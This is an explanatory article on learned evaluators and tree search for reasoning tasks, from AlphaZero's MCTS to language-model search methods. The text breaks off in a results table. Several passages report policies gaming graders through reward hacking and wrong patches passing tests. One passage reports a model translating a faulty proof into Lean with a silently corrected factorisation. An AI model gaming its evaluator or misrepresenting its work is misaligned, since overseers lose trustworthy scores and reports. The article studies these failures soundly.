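# Learned evaluators for reasoning tasks without a clear win condition

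## How search programs use a win condition

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores finished or unfinished attempts at a task. Developers build these models for work like informal proofs, medical advice or the choice of a research direction, where no rule settles whether an attempt has succeeded. They use the scores to pick one attempt out of many, to steer a search, or as the reward in further training. Much of the thinking behind these methods comes from programs that play chess and Go, which also contain a learned evaluator. But these games have a win condition, which is a rule, such as checkmate in chess, that settles without anyone's judgement whether a finished attempt has succeeded.

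For decades programmers wrote the scoring part of a game program by hand, including that of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997. This worked less well for Go. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), an essay whose author replicated one of the later systems, estimates that GnuGo, a typical hand-written program, played at about the 25th percentile of casual players. From 2006, newer programs scored a position by finishing the game many times with more or less random moves and counting how often each side won. These programs reached the 90th percentile. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) then described AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that added trained neural networks to the search and beat the European champion 5–0.

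### Position, policy and value

Noughts and crosses can illustrate the basic terms. A state is everything about the current position that affects what can happen next, which here means the marks on the board and whose turn it is. An action is a legal move. A policy chooses the moves by giving a probability to every action in every state. A rollout is one continuation of an unfinished game, played to the end by the policy. The win condition then assigns +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

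A value function gives the expected result from a state when a given policy plays out the rest of the game. Suppose a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and a hundred rollouts from a half-filled board end in 60 wins, 10 draws and 30 losses. The estimated value is (60 − 30)/100 = 0.30. With perfect players on both sides, the same board might be a certain draw, worth 0, so the 0.30 depends on the players who produced the rollouts as well as on the board.

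Chess and Go also have a value for every position under perfect play. In principle, one could compute it by working backwards from all the finished games, but there are too many of them. Silver and colleagues give about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game for Go, which makes roughly 10¹²³ and 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. A program can search far fewer sequences by using a value function to estimate a position's value instead of searching below it, and a policy to ignore most of the moves.

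### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses both devices. It grows a tree in small rounds, with states as nodes and moves as branches. Each branch carries running statistics: the number of visits N, the mean value Q those visits found, and the prior probability P that the policy gave the move before any search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the cleanest version, which AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero uses.

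A round begins with *selection*. Starting from the present position, the program follows at each node the branch with the highest Q + U, where U is a bonus for moves it has explored little, until it arrives at a position it has not yet evaluated. *Expansion* gives that position a branch for every legal move, each with zero visits. In the *evaluation* step the neural network takes the position and returns a probability for each move, which becomes that move's P, and a single number v, its estimate of the result. *Backup* then runs up the path to the root, adding one to every N and folding v into every Q, with the sign reversed at alternate levels because what is good for one player is bad for the other. (The original AlphaGo averaged the network's estimate with the result of a fast rollout. AlphaGo Zero dropped the rollouts.)

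The bonus comes from a selection formula with the name PUCT:

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

The constant c sets how much the search explores. A move with a high prior and few visits gets a large bonus, which shrinks as the visits accumulate, until Q settles the matter. Here is a choice between two moves with invented numbers, after 100 rounds and with c = 1:

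| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.70 × 10/81 = 0.086 | 0.586 |
| B | 0.30 | 20 | 0.46 | 0.30 × 10/21 = 0.143 | 0.603 |

In round 101, the search follows B, although A has the better average. Suppose the network gives the new position it reaches a value of −0.38, from the point of view of the player choosing between A and B. The values from B's first 20 visits summed to 9.2, so the total is now 8.82 over 21 visits. B's Q drops to 0.42 and its Q + U to 0.557. A's Q + U is higher, at 0.587, so the next round follows A.

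After the last round, the program chooses its move by visit count rather than Q. For the first 30 moves of each training game, AlphaGo Zero picked each move at random, with probability proportional to its visit count. In matches it took the most visited move. A high Q based on three visits may be a network error, but a move gets hundreds of visits only if its average stays high as the search goes deeper.

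### Training on the results of self-play

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward based on the outcome, and adjusts its policy to make the actions that led to high rewards more probable. AlphaGo's developers trained one of its networks this way, raising the probability of each move played in a won game and lowering the probability of each move played in a lost one. AlphaGo Zero made search part of the training loop. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which applied the same loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

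AlphaZero starts from a network with random parameters. It plays a game against itself, running 800 rounds of search before each move. At the end the rules give the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. For every position s in the game the program stores the share of search visits that each move received, π, together with z as seen by the player whose turn it was. So one result labels every position that led to it. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

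l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where p and v are the network's move probabilities and value estimate for s. The last term, with a constant c unrelated to the one in PUCT, only discourages large parameters. The updated network plays the next games.

Both main terms can be calculated for the position in the table. Suppose the network estimated v = 0.5 there. If the player goes on to win, the value term is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. If the player loses, it is (−1 − 0.5)² = 2.25, which corrects the network much more strongly. For the policy term, the search ended with 80 visits to A and 21 to B, so π is about (0.79, 0.21), compared with the network's (0.70, 0.30). The policy term is therefore −(0.79 ln 0.70 + 0.21 ln 0.30) = 0.535. If the network had matched the search exactly, the term would have been 0.514.

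The difference, 0.021, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average, under one of the distributions, of the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. It is zero when the two agree everywhere, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Researchers usually use it to measure how far training or selection has moved a model from its starting policy.

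In this loop, the search corrects the policy and the game result corrects the value function. The search also makes the program much stronger. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero's network at 3,055 Elo when it played its most probable move with no lookahead, and the full program at 5,185. A player rated 200 points higher is expected to win three games in four. Silver, Hubert and colleagues later reported in the journal paper *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish and lost 6, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong.

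### Three jobs of the win condition

AlphaZero's developers gave it almost no knowledge of chess beyond the rules, but the rules provide a lot. They determine which position each move leads to, when the game ends, and what the correct final score is, and they supply as many correct labels as the value function can use. Because a few lines of code can do all of this in a game, it is easy to miss that these functions are separable.

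A search program needs a rule for ending the game, because otherwise a line of play might never reach a result. In AlphaGo Zero's training, a game of Go stopped when both players passed or after 722 moves, and Silver and colleagues counted chess games that ran past a maximum length as draws. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero also resigned games that its own value estimates marked as lost, so a learned evaluator decided when those games ended. Its developers could check this evaluator because they made the program play one game in ten to the finish regardless. They set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in games the program could have won.

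Even in Go, scoring games correctly took a little work. Human players finish a game by agreeing who owns each point of the board, but a program playing millions of games against itself cannot rely on agreement. Silver and colleagues therefore trained with Tromp–Taylor scoring, which is fully mechanical, because the scoring systems people use are not well defined if play stops before the borders are settled. Their matches used Chinese rules. The code also has to implement the scoring rule correctly. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* includes edge cases in endgame scoring among the "countless bugs" in the replication, and a program in training cannot detect that such a score is wrong.

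A win condition lets a program label its training games without human judges. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess this way in nine hours. When Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo's value network on complete games between people, it memorised the outcomes, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on games it had not. Successive positions differ by a single stone but share one result, so the data contained far fewer independent examples than the number of positions suggested. Silver and colleagues fixed this by training on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, after which the errors were 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on unseen games. This fix depends on being able to score 30 million games automatically.

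The label z is correct only in the sense that it records the result of the game that was played, which may differ from the result under perfect play. A blunder on move 90 changes the label from +1 to −1 for all the sound positions before it. Over many games this noise averages out, leaving the value of the position for players of the program's current strength. That strength rises as training continues.

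### When more search corrects the evaluator, and when it cannot

The value network is wrong often enough that a game program needs some protection from its errors, and averaging provides part of it. Silver and colleagues point out that MCTS averages the network's estimates over a whole subtree, so errors tend to cancel, while the minimax search of classical chess programs (which assumes the best reply at every turn) carries the largest error up to the root. But averaging helps only to the extent that the network overrates some positions and underrates others. If it overrates every position of a certain kind, the average over those positions is too high as well.

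Search corrects the shared error when it reaches positions that the rules can score. Suppose the network gives +0.6 to every position after a certain move, but the move loses by force. The first ten visits return +0.6 each. Then the search gets deep enough to reach checkmate, which the program scores as −1 under the rules, without consulting the network. Five such rounds lower the move's average from 0.60 to 0.07, ten lower it to −0.20, and the search spends its remaining rounds on other moves. With unlimited rounds, this happens everywhere in the tree. In this sense, MCTS converges on optimal play and its evaluations converge on the optimal value function, a theoretical result that the AlphaGo work cites.

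Real searches have a limited number of rounds. Eight hundred rounds from the opening position of a chess game will hardly ever reach a mate, so a value error can seriously distort a single search. Training corrects much of the error, but more slowly. When the program plays the overrated move and loses, the −1 enters the training loss for every position along the way, and the next search starts from a better network. Both search and training can correct the error because the rules of the game, rather than the network, score the final position.

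For an informal proof or medical advice, a trained model has to score the finished attempts as well. If that model also gives +0.6 to the losing line when it is complete, the average stays at 0.60 however many times the search visits it. The search still converges, but on whatever the model scores highest. Training doesn't correct this, because the label z is now the model's own score. New information has to come from outside the loop, for example from human experts or an experiment. A commenter replying to *Planning in LLMs*, a post on applying AlphaGo's methods to language models, argued that AlphaZero can learn from search because it has a perfect simulator, so looking further into the tree is as good as observing the game again. The commenter said that a language model trained on another model's scores learns nothing new about the world, and expected it to end up exploiting the model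 that grades it.

The difference also appears in searches that don't use a tree. The simplest search, best-of-n, samples n complete attempts from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If a policy succeeds one time in ten, 16 independent attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. With a win condition, a program can always identify a success in the sample. A learned evaluator may score some wrong attempts higher than any correct one. If the sample includes such an attempt, the final answer will be wrong, and raising n makes this more likely.

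## What it means for a reasoning task to have no clear win condition

Outside games, a useful win condition is a rule that gives a verdict without anyone's judgement and matches what people wanted from the task. It must also be fast enough, and use few enough resources, for a search or a training run to apply it many thousands of times. A reasoning task has no clear win condition when no available rule meets all these requirements. A task can gain one later, for example when someone writes good tests for it. A task can also have a right answer without having a win condition. A mathematical conjecture, for instance, is true or false whether or not anyone can tell.

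### Four ways to lack a win condition

Sometimes nobody can state the goal fully. Researchers can give a useful but partial account of what makes a question worth a year's work: it is new, it is tractable, and other people would use the result. But a proposal can have all of these properties and still be pointless, so a rule that checks only for them can accept a bad proposal.

Other goals are easy to state but hard to check, such as "This program has no security holes." Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* that establishing this can take a full security audit or exhaustive formal verification. A company might pay for that once, but not for every program that a model writes during training.

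In medicine, the problem is often delay. A doctor advising on cancer treatment may want the patient to be alive in five years, which anyone can check, but only once the five years have passed. By contrast, AlphaZero's self-play in chess produced about 1,360 game results per second. Delayed results also tend to be noisy. A patient can do badly after good advice, so it takes many patients to judge one piece of advice.

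Finally, competent people may disagree about whether an attempt has succeeded. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. At those rates, if each committee accepted 250 of 1,000 papers, they would agree on 125 acceptances and disagree on 250 papers, whereas two committees choosing at random would disagree on about 375. So the decisions depend partly on the papers themselves, but an evaluator trained on one committee's decisions would partly learn that committee's tastes.

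The remedy depends on which of these problems a task has. More money buys more checks, and old records can supply results that would otherwise take years. Extra reviewers average out some disagreement, but they can't settle a difference in what people value. More checking doesn't help if the goal is missing from the rule. Choosing a research direction has all four problems.

### From formal proof to expert judgement

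Tasks differ in how much of the goal a mechanical check can cover. This table runs from the most checkable to the least:

| Method of checking | What a pass establishes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The statement misrepresents the problem |
| Tests | The program works on the tested inputs | A wrong program passes |
| Reference answer | The final answer matches the key | The key is wrong, or bad reasoning reaches the right answer |
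| Expert judgement | A qualified person finds the attempt convincing | Experts miss errors or disagree |

Formal proof comes closest to having the clear rules of a game. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer checks every step of a proof. Software tests run the whole program, but only on inputs that somebody thought of. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, uses such tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that on 28.5% of sampled tasks from this benchmark, a persistent attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

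Programs that match answers against a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7–14% of correct answers, often because the form differs, as when the answer is 1/2 and the key has 0.5. On general science questions, they reject 42–65% of correct answers. They also need a key, which limits them to problems that somebody has already solved, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

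Experts can consider things that nobody wrote down, but they are slow. Developers therefore use language models as substitutes, including some trained specially to grade proofs. This can reduce accuracy even on tasks that a rule could grade. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on competition mathematics in which a language model had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a rule-based checker had no false positives.

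The tasks in the upper rows of the table still require human judgement, but people exercise it earlier, when they write the formal statement, the tests or the answer key. The advantage is that they judge once per problem instead of once per attempt.

### Hard cases

An informal proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose, does not belong in the top row, even though mathematicians can in principle translate a valid one into Lean. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI said the correctness of its attempts at ten research-level problems was hard to establish without expert review. Even a successful translation does not show that the prose is right. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. A user gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the factorisation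 (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. The user asked for the same argument in Lean, and the model returned code that compiled but used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem has a win condition here, but the written proof does not, because someone has to judge whether the code and the prose make the same argument.

The same gap appeared in a much larger proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and released Lean code with the paper. Bastounis and colleagues found a lemma for which the paper claims a bound using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five, which makes it weaker. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does solve the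 problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. That result concerns all possible mathematical texts, so we can't infer from it how often models mistranslate ordinary proofs.

A formal proof can also be flawless but address the wrong problem. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If someone formalises "find every natural number n with n − 5 = 0" without allowing for this, the problem has six solutions, from 0 to 5, and Lean will certify a proof that all six are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal-mathematics benchmarks that listed 4,833 possible faults, including trivially true statements and unprovable ones, although the auditors proved only 398 of the faults mechanically.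 Each formal statement has a clear win condition, but the original problem shares it only if the two match, and a person has to judge whether they do.

OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results, mixed results from different rows of the table. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalisation. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, the error invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of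 the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked. The only test for those is whether experts find them convincing, which requires experts to understand them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

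Formalising the rest would settle whether the formal statements are true, but not whether they are worth knowing. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also had no win condition when it chose the 722 papers as significant from the output on roughly 4,000 problems, a selection reported in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

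AI research is harder to check than mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credits and additional computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers, gave them 2/6 and 1/6 overall, and rejected both. These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, so this is weaker evidence than a blind review, but they rated their confidence at 4/5 and 5/5. The verdicts were clear even though no rule produced them, so lacking a win condition doesn't make every attempt hard to judge. The NeurIPS committees probably disagreed mostly about papers near the borderline.

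### The argument that checking is easier than producing

The case for using learned evaluators on these tasks is that it is often easier to recognise good work than to produce it. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Telling a good attempt from a bad one takes less skill or computation than producing a good one.
2. The policy produces a good attempt at least occasionally.
3. A model can learn to do the checking, and remains accurate on the attempts that the policy actually produces.
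4. Good attempts are common enough, compared with the evaluator's false acceptances, that most of the high scores go to them.

If all four hold, keeping the highest-scoring attempts gives better results than the policy alone, and training on them should improve the policy.

Sudoku satisfies the first premise, since filling the grid takes a search but checking it only requires looking at each row, column and box. Zeng and colleagues give multiplying two large matrices as an example where checking takes about as much work as solving. Even there, a randomised check that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s takes far less computation than redoing the multiplication. So whether checking is easier than solving can depend on whether anyone has found an efficient check.

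The second premise failed in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats. The reviewers checked the drafts fairly well, but the agents never produced a good one for them to select.

The third premise is doubtful when the policy is strong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an evaluator without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. As for the fourth, an evaluator with fixed error rates is much less useful on a harder problem, where fewer attempts are good. Suppose it accepts 90% of good attempts and 10% of bad ones. If one attempt in ten is good, it will accept 90 good and 90 bad attempts out of 1,000. If one in a hundred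 is good, it will accept 9 good and 99 bad.

The deep-search study by Zeng and colleagues shows that checking an answer can take much less work than finding one. In deep search, a model answers an obscure question by searching the web many times. One question asks for a 1992 video game from a series whose first game featured in a well-known record book and whose fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game could take a long time, but a few searches are enough to check a suggestion. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of such questions, the open model GLM-4.5 averaged 75.3 tool calls to find an answer and 18.0 to check one. The evaluator was the same model, prompted instead to check the conditions and give a confidence score.

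With eight attempts per question and a majority vote, GLM-4.5 got 35.7% right. Increasing this to 32 attempts raised accuracy to 40.8% and took about 560 more tool calls. Having the evaluator check the original eight answers, and weighting the votes by its scores, raised accuracy to 45% with about 100 more calls. The difference in tool calls is a more solid finding than the difference between 45% and 40.8%, which is only about four of the experiment's 100 questions and could easily be chance.

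These questions suit an evaluator unusually well because each has a short answer and a list of conditions that the model can look up separately. An informal proof has no such list, so the reader must follow the whole argument, and one bad step can invalidate it. For a research direction, the most important facts may not exist yet. Zeng and colleagues met a milder version of this problem on another benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, where checking an answer was about as hard as finding it, and they didn't use an evaluator there. Skill at finding answers also doesn't guarantee skill at checking them. Tongyi DeepResearch was much better than GLM-4.5 at finding answers but poor at checking them, so Zeng and colleagues used GLM-4.5 as the evaluator.

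### Where the improvement comes from

Even if checking is easier, it is unclear how far a model can improve by training on another model's verdicts. The commenter on *Planning in LLMs* who contrasted language models with AlphaZero asked of any such scheme, "where does improvement come from?" The commenter thought it could come either from extra computation, which draws out something already implicit in the model, or from new data.

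In Go, a search supplies both, because the tree defined by the game's rules contains everything there is to know about the game. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches with a learned model of the game, can keep this advantage if it occasionally plays real games and uses them to correct its model. A language model trained from scratch on another model's verdicts has no such tree, and the commenter expected it to eventually produce a peculiar kind of gibberish that the grader scores highly.

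One reply is that a model can improve a long way with extra computation, by reasoning at length about a problem and then training to reach its best answer directly. The commenter accepted that this works but said the gains had always run out after two or three rounds. That number may be out of date, since the discussion dates from the time of ChatGPT-3.5. The commenter also acknowledged that mathematics is a partial exception, because it has much less of an outside world to learn about. A proof search checked by Lean has fixed rules, much as a game does.

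Another commenter, faul_sname, proposed a method that relies on output being easier to check than to generate. A model inserts a mistake into a valid chain of reasoning, then practises finding the first error and recovering from it, with the original chain available to show whether the recovery worked. The commenter expected progress for as long as recognising good output remained easier than generating it, and thought the limit might be quite high. The objector replied that training removes this advantage, because a model trained to produce only the outputs it considers better eventually can't tell them apart, and training then stalls or collapses.

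The objector suggested bringing in outside data selectively. A model would build a large tree of arguments, find the uncertain premise that most affects the conclusion, such as whether a certain drug improves survival in a certain group of cancer patients, and have a human expert or an experiment check it. Training on the answer would correct every line of reasoning that depended on that premise. The deep-search evaluator also used outside data, since it looked up facts on the web, so its success doesn't refute the objection. For medical advice, an experiment brings back the cost and delay that made an evaluator attractive, so the scheme is worthwhile only if a few well-chosen answers can replace a great many verdicts.

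## Searching over lines of reasoning

Best-of-n applies its evaluator only to finished attempts. Searching within an attempt, as a chess program searches within a game, requires equivalents of positions and moves. The position, or state, is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and a move, or action, is the next piece of writing. Adding that piece produces the next state, so nobody has to write rules for what each move does. The search program can return to any earlier state by giving the model the text up to that point.

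### Choosing the length of a step

The rules of a game determine what counts as a move, but in text the designer has to choose what counts as a step. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a single token is usually too little to judge. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) recommend steps small enough for the model to produce varied candidates and big enough for an evaluator to assess. In their experiments, a step was a word or two in a crossword, one equation in an arithmetic puzzle, or a short plan for a piece of writing.

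Other programs end a step at each line break or after a fixed number of tokens. *DeepSearch* (2025), which uses tree search during training, tested steps of 128 to 1,024 tokens and settled on 256. With a limit of 16,384 tokens per attempt, that allows about 64 steps. Longer steps made the tree narrower and the search less likely to find a correct solution. At the extreme, each state is a complete solution and each action revises it. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes this approach in its survey of the field.

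### Too many branches, and too many alike

Text branches far more widely than Go, which has about 250 legal moves per position. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a ten-token step can take about 10⁴⁵ forms. Nearly all of these are gibberish, and the policy gives them almost no probability, so the program samples a few steps, often about five, and treats them as the only legal moves. If the sample doesn't include a good step, more search below that point won't help. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem by giving every legal move a branch.

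Many of the sampled steps also express the same thought in different words, such as "13 − 9 = 4" and "First, subtract 9 from 13 to get 4." Suppose the policy gives 90% of its probability to wordings of one idea. There is then about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five independent samples will all express that idea, leaving the evaluator to choose between phrasings. For short steps, Yao and colleagues ask the model to list several different candidates in one response, which reduces repetition. For paragraph-length steps, they found that independent samples were varied enough.

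Repetition also occurs deeper in the tree. A chess program can detect that two orders of moves lead to the same position by comparing the boards. But two texts that have reached the same point in an argument rarely match word for word, so a program searching over lines of reasoning usually searches below both.

### From best-of-n to beam search

Scoring each step separately can solve many more problems with the same amount of generated text. Suppose a problem takes three steps and the policy gets each one right 40% of the time. A whole attempt has a 6.4% chance of success (0.4³), and five attempts have a 28% chance of including at least one success. If the program instead samples five candidates for each step and keeps the best before moving on, each step has a 92% chance of including at least one right candidate. With a perfect evaluator, the program therefore solves the problem 78% of the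 time.

The disadvantage is that the evaluator must choose correctly three times instead of once, and must judge unfinished work. If it picks a correct candidate only 80% of the time when one is available, the success rate drops from 78% to 40%. With the same error rate, the success rate of best-of-five drops from 28% to 23%.

Step-level beam search protects against some of these errors by keeping several partial attempts, b of them, instead of one:

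1. Sample k possible next steps for each partial attempt.
2. Score all the extended attempts, of which there are up to b × k.
3. Keep the b with the highest scores and discard the others.
4. Repeat until the attempts are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

Game of 24 is a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic, using each once, to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a model might propose three first steps: 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10; 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13; and 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. With b = 2, a search with a good evaluator keeps the first two, because 10, 13 and 13 can't make 24. But both lead to the solution (10 − 4) × (13 − 9), with the subtractions in a different order, so the beam contains only one line of reasoning.

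Beam search never returns to an attempt it has discarded. Depth-first search follows one line until the evaluator rejects it, then backs up to try another. MCTS keeps every branch and revisits branches as their average values change.

### Where early systems got their scores

Yao and colleagues used beam search on Game of 24, with GPT-4 as both policy and evaluator. They prompted GPT-4 three times per state to rate whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The search did not consult an answer key. It solved 74% of 100 puzzles with a beam width of 5 and 45% with a beam width of 1. A single chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, solved 4%. With 100 chains per puzzle, at least one was correct for only 49% of the puzzles. About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first equation.

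*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that this search made about 280 model calls per puzzle, four for each of about 70 states, and that three-quarters of the calls were for evaluation. The experiment shows that a language model can guide a search, but the puzzle doesn't require a language model. An ordinary program can solve it easily, since four numbers allow only about 13,000 expressions, as *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) estimates.

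On small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used depth-first search and had GPT-4 reject any grid with a clue it considered impossible to fill. The search solved 4 of 20 crosswords, but GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct grids because it didn't recognise rare words, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum". Without these rejections, the search found the correct grid for four crosswords, including three it had previously failed to solve, but it submitted only one of the four because it had no reliable way to identify the correct grid.

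*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which uses MCTS and has the language model predict the result of each step. In Blocksworld, a benchmark about stacking blocks, the model proposes a move and then, with a different prompt, describes where the blocks end up, and this description becomes the new state. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, RAP simulates one line to the end in each round and uses the rewards along it to update the tree.

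RAP's reward in Blocksworld combines the log-probability that the model gave the move with a bonus that grows with the number of goal conditions the predicted state meets. The program doesn't need an answer key, because the problem includes the goal, but it can only check the goal conditions as accurately as the model predicts the state. With 20 rounds of search, the open model LLaMA-33B solved every problem that needed two moves, 88% of those that needed four and 42% of those that needed six. With chain-of-thought prompting, it solved 17%, 2% and 0%, respectively.

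The gains were smaller on GSM8K, grade-school word problems where RAP had no stated goal to compare with. Each step is a subquestion and its answer. The score combines the model's own rating of the subquestion with its confidence in the answer, measured as the share of sampled answers that agree. Seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.7, but if the model misreads the problem the same way every time, the confidence is 1. After ten rounds, RAP got 48.6% of the problems right, compared with 29.4% for a single chain of thought. A majority vote over ten chains, which needs neither a tree nor an evaluator, got 46.8%. Combining the answers from all of RAP's rounds raised its accuracy to 51.6%.

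Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) presented in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adds information from outside the model. A step can be an action, such as looking up a Wikipedia page, and the result becomes part of the state. LATS then gives the state the value

V = λ × LM + (1 − λ) × SC

where LM is the model's own score for the attempt so far, SC is higher for actions that the model samples repeatedly, and λ sets the balance between them. If an attempt fails, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the program adds the note to later prompts.

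LATS used the answer key in one of its best-known experiments. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the program checked each finished answer against the key and stopped searching when it found a correct one. LATS got 63% of the questions right, with up to 50 attempts at each. Zhou and colleagues disclose this and gave the same help to the methods they compared it with, so the comparison is fair, but a user with a new question has no key. The model's own score still mattered, because the key applies only to finished answers. Without the model's score, accuracy dropped to 37%.

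In their programming experiments, Zhou and colleagues had the model write its own tests and set the reward to the share of these that a program passed. They used the benchmark's real tests only to grade the final program. GPT-3.5 solved 83.8% of HumanEval problems with LATS and 46.9% with a chain of thought.

### DeepSeek's reasons for abandoning tree search

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported two failed approaches from the early development of their reasoning model R1. One used process evaluators, which score each step of a solution. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which charts how research projects developed, summarises why they gave up on it. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The researchers also wrote that a learned process evaluator "inevitably leads to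 reward hacking", meaning that the policy learns to get high scores without reasoning better. Retraining the evaluator to prevent this takes extra computation. "Inevitably" is a strong claim to base on one group's experience, but the difficulties of defining and judging steps apply to anyone who wants to score them.

The other attempt was modelled on AlphaZero. The researchers used a value model to guide a search for answers, trained both the policy and the value model on the results, and repeated the process. They found that the space of possible texts was exponentially larger than the search space in chess, so they limited how far the search could extend each node, but this could leave the model stuck with a mediocre line of reasoning. The value model guided every step, so its quality directly affected the output, and it was hard to train well. The researchers couldn't reproduce the round-to-round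 improvement of the value network in Go. They accepted that tree search can improve answers when it uses a value model trained beforehand, but they failed to make the model improve repeatedly through its own searches.

### Changing how the search divides its effort

Later work suggests that the rule for choosing branches caused some of tree search's problems. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) tested an AlphaZero-style search on Llama2-7B, a small open model from 2023, with a value network trained on correct and incorrect solutions. Accuracy levelled off and then fell as the search was given more computation. In the searches that went wrong, the selection formula had concentrated the search on a few steps and neglected others that might have been better, and the program then favoured the step with the most visits.

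ReSCALE leaves both models unchanged and replaces the selection rule. At the root it uses sequential halving, which repeatedly drops the worse half of the candidates. With eight candidate steps and 24 rounds of search, each candidate first gets one round. The best four get two more rounds each, and the best two of those get four more each. The program then picks the better of those two. This prevents any candidate from using up the budget early. ReSCALE also adds random noise when it ranks the candidates, so that it doesn't always favour the steps to which the policy assigns the highest probability.

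The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over various settings. The large budget was 16,000–18,000 tokens per problem on GSM8K and 4,000–6,000 on Game of 24.

| Task | Search | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | AlphaZero-style | 56.0 | 56.7 | 53.6 |
| GSM8K | ReSCALE | 55.1 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| Game of 24 | AlphaZero-style | 74.4 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
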